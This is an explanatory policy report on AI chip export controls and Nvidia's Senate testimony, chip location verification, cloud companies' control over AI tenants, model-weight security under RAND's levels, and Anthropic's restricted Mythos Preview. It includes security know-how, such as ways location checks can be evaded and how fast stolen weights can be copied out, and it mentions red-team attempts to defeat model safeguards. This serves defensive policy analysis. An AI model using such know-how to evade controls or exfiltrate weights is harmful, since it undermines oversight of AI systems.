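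Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating for possible diversion of chips to China. Huang testified that he first learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so.

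That defence is about what Nvidia believed, and the company often has limited knowledge of where its chips end up. In testimony quoted in PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang explained that Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who build servers and sell them on. But a seller that earns money from each sale has a weak incentive to find out more. Nvidia has now created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls.

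Better checks on buyers would still miss some Chinese use, such as remote access to chips in other countries. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, listed such access alongside smuggling in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Huang, the board and the White House

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

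Trump at first called for Apple's Tim Cook to take over at Nvidia, writing that "A Legend replaces a Legend". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang disclosed at the hearing that Trump had also phoned him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. On 23 November, less than two weeks after Huang resigned, the board reinstated him, and Trump claimed the credit. The board cited input from the government in saying that the reinstatement posed no national security risk.

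Neither Huang nor the White House has formal control of Nvidia. Huang owns only a few per cent of the shares, and the government has no board seat or veto over appointments. The directors could have kept him out. His absence was too short to show how much the company depends on him, because chips take years to design and a change of leader would mainly affect future products.

The government's influence comes from its other powers. It decides what Nvidia may sell to China, and it is investigating one of the company's customers. It also had information about Alice Huang that the board lacked, so its assurances mattered to the board. Directors would find it hard to appoint someone the president strongly opposed. Still, Trump's public suggestion wasn't enough to get Cook hired.

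The episode also raises doubts about how independently the administration can police Nvidia. During the Senate hearing, Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if investigators found nothing important. The senators want to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, and have authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

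### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would let the seller or the government check whether a chip is still roughly where the buyer said it would be. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. Satellite navigation would not work well, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside a data centre.

Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that it was made with that chip's key, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

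Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal can have covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 500 km away. Radio signals travel at the full speed of light, about 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would allow for a distance of up to 750 km.

A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one proves little because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. How much a quick reply shows also depends on the server's distance from China. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China, which is well over 1,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server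 there in even 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

The test has other limits. It shows roughly where a chip is but not who is using it, so a Chinese company could rent a chip that is where it should be over the internet. A chip that does not respond may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Someone who extracted the secret key could put it in a different device near the server. The system would give inspectors a list of missing chips, but they would still have to visit data centres to look for them.

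Location tracking would be cheap to run. IAPS researchers think the software update could cost less than $1 million, Transformer reports. They also estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. In a demonstration with H100 chips, the researchers used ordinary servers rented from Google, so a new network may not be necessary.

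### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals would have the chip itself enforce the terms of a licence. In one design, which researchers at RAND described in 2024, a chip works only while it holds a valid permit. The permit covers a set amount of use or time, and the chip checks the permit's digital signature before working. If the owner breaks the terms, the issuing authority doesn't renew the permit, and the chip slows down or stops. Another design lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a large training cluster.

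Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect. This would work better against smuggling than location checks alone, because a stolen chip would lose its value when its licence ran out. It would also give whoever signs the licences power over lawful users. A hacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and a government could cut off an ally in a trade dispute.

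The fear of back doors comes mainly from this second kind of control. In July 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Nvidia replied that they had no kill switches or back doors and argued that such features would be a bad idea. A location check needs neither, because the chip only signs a number and sends it back, which gives the server no access to the data the chip is processing and no way to turn it off. But a foreign customer can't easily confirm that an update does only this, and an American law requiring the update would give the customer reason to be suspicious and might lead it to choose Huawei instead.

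### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster is among the sponsors of the House version. As drafted, the bill requires some way to track the location of advanced chips, which could be data centre inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. The choice matters because if Megaspeed did keep Nvidia from checking some of its chips, as Huang testified, a signed statement from such a customer would be weak evidence. A signal check would at least have shown which chips did not respond.

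The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private technical discussions, reacting along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this". He made the claim to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

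Nvidia's own products support Foster's argument, however. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia's recent chips. But the association also represents other companies, whose products may lack the necessary keys. A tool for willing customers is also easier to build than one that works when an owner tries to fake a chip's location.

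The two sides also disagree about whether companies could comply in time. The bill gives them 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the key needed for tracking. If so, a software update could be enough.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the administration to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced chips for China and six other places. Mast compared this to Congress's review of missile sales. The version now before Congress would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

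Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, approved adding both bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. The negotiated text, released on 8 December, contains both acts and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the text also requires licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote within days. The Senate must then pass the bill and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance than they would alone.

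An 18-month ban would last until the middle of 2028. By then, Blackwell chips, which began shipping in late 2024, would be over three years old and at least a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. The ban would stop the president from allowing Blackwell exports as part of a deal, as he did with the H200.

### Whether the controls have worked

The controls have made good chips scarce in China. Smuggling is evidence of this, because buyers would not need shell companies in Malaysia if they could buy the chips openly at home. China also had only about 15% of the capacity in known AI supercomputers in 2025, against about 75% for the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. The controls account for only part of that gap, because American companies also spend more on data centres and Beijing has discouraged purchases since 2025.

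Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. DeepSeek built its V3 model on chips that the first version of the rules allowed, and by July 2026 Chinese models had most of the traffic on OpenRouter. The shortage probably hinders them more in serving many users and running many experiments than in training one good model. It is harder to judge whether the controls have achieved their original purpose of slowing China's armed forces, because a military needs far fewer chips than a consumer service and smuggling could supply them.

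Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia in China. Its Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800, or four-fifths of an H200's. Huawei links 384 of these chips in a single system to make up for the lower performance of each one, but this uses much more electricity. Production volume is a greater problem for Huawei than performance. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips in 2026.

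Huang argues that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. On this view, every H200 sold in China takes a customer from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. The argument would be strong if Huawei had unsold chips. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power and takes little business from Huawei. Limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory hold down Huawei's output. If those limits fail and Huawei can meet Chinese demand, banning Nvidia's chips will reduce Nvidia's sales and deny China very little.

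## The cloud companies that own most AI computing power

Governments use export licences to control which countries a chip may go to, and the company that installs the chip in a data centre then decides who uses it. A few American companies own most AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users of these chips, own almost none.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips separately from who uses them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 at about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly series. Meta, which had roughly a tenth, did not rent chips to outsiders, so the four that did owned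 about 60%.

No public register of chip owners exists, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI starts with the chipmakers' revenue, works out how many chips they sold, and divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits between them. Epoch AI treats Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they develop, and counts all of Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned.

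Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the middle result and a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, the middle result is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

The conversion to H100-equivalents uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s, though real performance depends on the task. The data include a chip once the seller delivers it, which can be months before it runs. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to add the millions of chips needed to change the overall results much.

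### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American developers with the most compute. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | a guess at its share of Google's chips |
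| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | a guess at its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its known data centres |

The evidence for Anthropic's computing power comes from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies this by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt to get 1.19 million. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the difference.

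Google owns nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI uses, but its own laboratory, DeepMind, may have less than OpenAI. To estimate DeepMind's share, Epoch AI assumes that 69% of the 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned were running. It assigns 46% of those to DeepMind, because Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs advertising and search.

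Most of the gap between who owns AI computing power and who uses it comes from renting. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Cloud companies also run copies of both developers' models for their own customers. A developer may earn money from the chips running those copies without being able to use them for research.

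The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide, so more than half were used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running open-weight models.

These figures are a year old, and Epoch AI's ownership series still ends in December 2025. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It had spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, at about threefold a year, so the order in the table may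 have changed.

### What an owner can do to a tenant

A data-centre owner can refuse a customer, limit how many chips it gets, or suspend its account. It is technically possible to suspend an account in minutes, although the contract may require notice. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service within about a week.

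A cloud company can also check who its customers are and report on them. It can use the usage records it keeps for billing to estimate roughly how large a model a customer could be training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report a model to the government.

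The pattern of activity can also help distinguish training from inference, but it doesn't reveal what the model is for. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while inference activity rises and falls with the number of users.

Encryption protects a customer's files in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine could in principle read it then. Nvidia's H100 and later chips offer a mode called confidential computing that stops even the machine's operator from reading the data. The operator can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Even without this mode, contracts usually forbid cloud companies from looking at customers' content, so a cloud company may know very little about a customer's work even though it could easily stop it.

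### Cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes regulating AI through cloud companies. These companies would secure the models on their servers, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers tell regulators, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off service. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A regulator would deal with a few cloud companies instead of searching for every developer.

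In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks were also based on an order from Trump's first term, which stayed in place.

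In 2024 California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a very large model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2026 licence terms for Nvidia's H200 chip include a limited form of customer checking, requiring exporters to list certain remote users.

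Under the proposal, a customer could stay below the threshold at each cloud by dividing its work among several. Splitting one training run this way is slow and awkward, but splitting experiments or inference is easy. Better record-keeping at one company would not fix this. A regulator would have to add up reports from all the clouds, including those outside its jurisdiction.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

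The best-documented case of a cloud company cutting off a military customer involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to discuss moving sensitive data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit had used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it choose targets for air strikes. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

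Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry that spring and said it had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the article appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a second review. Employees were also protesting, and some occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own financial accounts, emails and other business records, and had not opened the customer's files. These records supported parts of the report, including what it said about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity work for Israel.

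Microsoft suspended the service seven weeks after the article, and by then the unit had probably moved the data. The Guardian's sources said the unit had done so within days of publication and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the army's operations had not been harmed. Microsoft enforced its rules by suspending the service, but there is little evidence that this stopped the surveillance.

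Microsoft had the power to act long before September, but it did not know, or had not looked into, what its customer was doing. It learned this from journalists, who alerted the customer at the same time. Stored recordings are much easier to move than a service that depends on hundreds of thousands of chips, so a large AI developer could not have left as quickly.

A customer can also negotiate a contract that prevents a cloud company from suspending its service. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids both companies from cutting off Israel's access, even for uses that break their normal terms of service.

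### Renting restricted chips from abroad

American export law covers moving a chip to another country, but the Commerce Department has generally treated renting out the chip's computing power as a service, which needs no licence. A Chinese company can therefore use chips in Malaysia or Indonesia that it could not import. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought for a data centre in Jakarta.

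The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for such access where it poses a serious risk to national security. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The defence bill now before Congress reportedly contains a similar requirement.

Opponents of a strict ban can point out that renting leaves the owner in control, because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while a chip already in Shenzhen can't be recalled. Chinese developers who rent American chips also have less reason to buy Huawei's. But customers keep the models they train on rented chips, so cutting off access is more effective against inference than against training. Enforcement would also depend on identity checks, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in Singapore as easily as a smuggler can set up a shell company there.

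### SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which develops the Grok models and built the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to its competitor Anthropic. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its usage and revenue were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had spare chips partly because it had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

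Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this right was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. The programmer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called the arrangement a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with terms running into 2029, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. The ordinary cancellation clause may matter more because it requires no finding of harm. Either side may cancel with 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and after March 2027 for the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Anthropic could therefore lose the first part of this capacity in April 2027 and the rest by the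 end of May.

SpaceX would lose a lot too. Anthropic provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Google pays it about $920 million a month, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). Another customer, which SpaceX has not named, is due to start paying $1.11 billion a month in December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). By late November, Anthropic and Google were providing more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

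SpaceX has told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier compute is so scarce. If so, Anthropic would struggle to find replacement chips, and the 90-day clause would favour SpaceX even though it applies equally to both companies.

### Whether owners have decisive power

Ownership of AI computing power is not highly concentrated by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google had about 25%, Meta about 11%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 35%. Depending on how those three divided their share, the index is roughly 1,150 to 1,500, below merger authorities' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. A customer in a dispute with one cloud company can approach several others, as Unit 8200 apparently did.

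Large developers have also spread their work across several suppliers. Anthropic now rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its suppliers. Long contracts protect developers from suddenly being refused service. Some suppliers also have other reasons to keep them as customers, since Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology.

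Developers are starting to buy chips as well. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Amazon will sell its Trainium chips for use outside its own cloud from late 2027, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A developer that owns its chips still needs a building and power, but a cloud company can't reassign those chips to another customer.

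The argument that these owners have power over AI companies is that a large tenant would need a long time to move. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips, apparently all or mostly for Anthropic. That was about two-fifths of all the computing power Anthropic used. The campus runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, so engineers would have to adapt some software before it ran well on Nvidia's. Few owners would have that much capacity free, and rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026.

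Building a replacement data center usually takes years, mainly because of the wait for electricity. xAI got the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 running in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory and gas turbines. Few developers could count on finding such a building, and those that did would still have to wait for chips.

Before Anthropic's deal with SpaceX more than doubled in size, the financial research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but it may not be able to buy replacement capacity soon enough. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company has $213.8 billion of compute arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated, and it expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. Its firm commitments over the same year are much larger,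 at about $45.8 billion, but a full year of SpaceX capacity at December's rate would cost another $37 billion.

One cloud company acting alone could set a large developer back by months and might give a competitor the lead. It probably could not put the developer out of business, and it could do little to stop a model that the developer can run elsewhere. Several cloud companies acting together would have far more power. All five hyperscalers are American, so the US government could in principle give them all the same order at once, and no other country could replace that capacity soon. Competition between them would give a developer little protection against such an order.

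### Proposals for checks, reporting and public compute

Identity checks would be most useful for large rentals. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, which would spare students and most businesses. A cloud company should find out who ultimately owns a large customer and who will use the chips, since the customer may be a reseller. The checks would help enforce export rules but would not restrain a well-known customer with a valid contract.

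Cloud companies could report to a regulator only each customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used. Even this would reveal commercial secrets, such as when a developer is training its next model, so the regulator would need strict limits on who sees the data. Requiring cloud companies to give a written reason and a quick appeal when they suspend a customer would make it harder for them to use safety as a pretext for evicting a competitor. An emergency exception could still allow an immediate shutdown.

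Developers can protect themselves by using several providers, keeping their software working on more than one kind of chip, and negotiating notice periods longer than the time they would need to move. Ninety days' notice is too short for a site the size of Colossus 1. But using several providers also makes a dangerous model harder to stop, because a regulator would have to reach every provider that runs it. Shared emergency procedures between clouds would reduce that problem, but they would make it easier to cut off a lawful customer everywhere at once.

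Publicly owned computing power would give researchers an alternative to commercial owners. The United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Together they provide about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The European Union has proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

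Machines of Isambard-AI's size cannot train a rival to the leading models, but researchers can use them to test open-weight models and do safety research without a cloud company's permission. A public machine large enough to train models that compete with OpenAI's would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government that owned it would also have the same power as a cloud company to refuse or evict users, so a body that ministers could not overrule in individual cases would need to allocate access.

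## Claude Mythos Preview and the security of model weights

A developer that loses access to a data centre still has its model's weights, but a thief could copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs, and the developer could not monitor the stolen copy or block dangerous requests to it.

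In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic kept the weights and let about 50 organisations use the model over the internet.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and would fit on a portable disk. Transferring it would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second.

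Security researchers therefore recommend a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief who got past every other defence would still need three months to copy them out, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap should be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controlled the software could remove a software limit.

Ordinary use needs much less data than theft does. One megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words of English a second, more than enough for a small research team. But a service that sends 100,000 people ten words a second each needs about 48 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the whole file in two days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about these caps. Some thought they would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate work.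 Both groups could be right about different models, because a cap suits a model used only by the developer's own staff much better than one with millions of customers.

### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

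| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | password rules, software updates, records of access |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort | weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | tightly limited access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
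| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state agencies | hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | complete isolation from outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

RAND mainly advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and paying skilled outsiders to test the defences. The experts broadly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national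 security agencies.

The levels summarise expert judgement and come with no measured rate of success. Successful state operations often stay secret, so public cases probably understate the danger.

The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that companies had given to outsiders, and did not require a state's resources. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights appeared online about a week later. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Stronger security at the companies' own data centres could not have protected these copies.

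### What developers had achieved by 2026

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. The security standard it adopted then was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop the most capable states.

Developers are still years from that goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements that would let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The non-profit task force behind it consulted security staff from the leading developers, including OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy chief. They designed the requirements to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that a company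 must plan years ahead.

In this design, the weights stay in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only approved code can run there, and hardware limits outgoing data. Staff must carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

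Complete isolation suits a model that a company uses for its own research, but customers need access to a commercial model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models that a company could build today with proven technology. The facility's limited connections and fixed software make it suitable mainly for national security and emergency work.

Governments have done less. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemicals, and set out four options for AI:

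- a law that sets security standards, with inspections and the power to suspend a developer's operations
- security conditions for selling AI to the federal government
- an industry body that certifies its members
- voluntary cooperation between companies and the government

They expect the first option to be the most secure and the most expensive for developers. It best suits a model like Mythos, because the developer pays for security but other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. For less dangerous models, the cheaper options may be enough.

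### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan for the owners of important software to fix serious flaws before other developers had models similar to Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of these flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

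The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They reached the model through Anthropic or a cloud service, so none of them needed a copy of the weights.

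On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the slowest part of the work.

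The same announcement said that no developer, as far as Anthropic knew, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that blocked or limited its work in risky areas. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards and had found no universal method, though it expected that someone eventually would. Only a week separated the announcement from the release, and Anthropic stood to earn money from the release while also judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

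Access has continued to widen. In October Anthropic created three tiers of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify.

### How large the advance was

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately.

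The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

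It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

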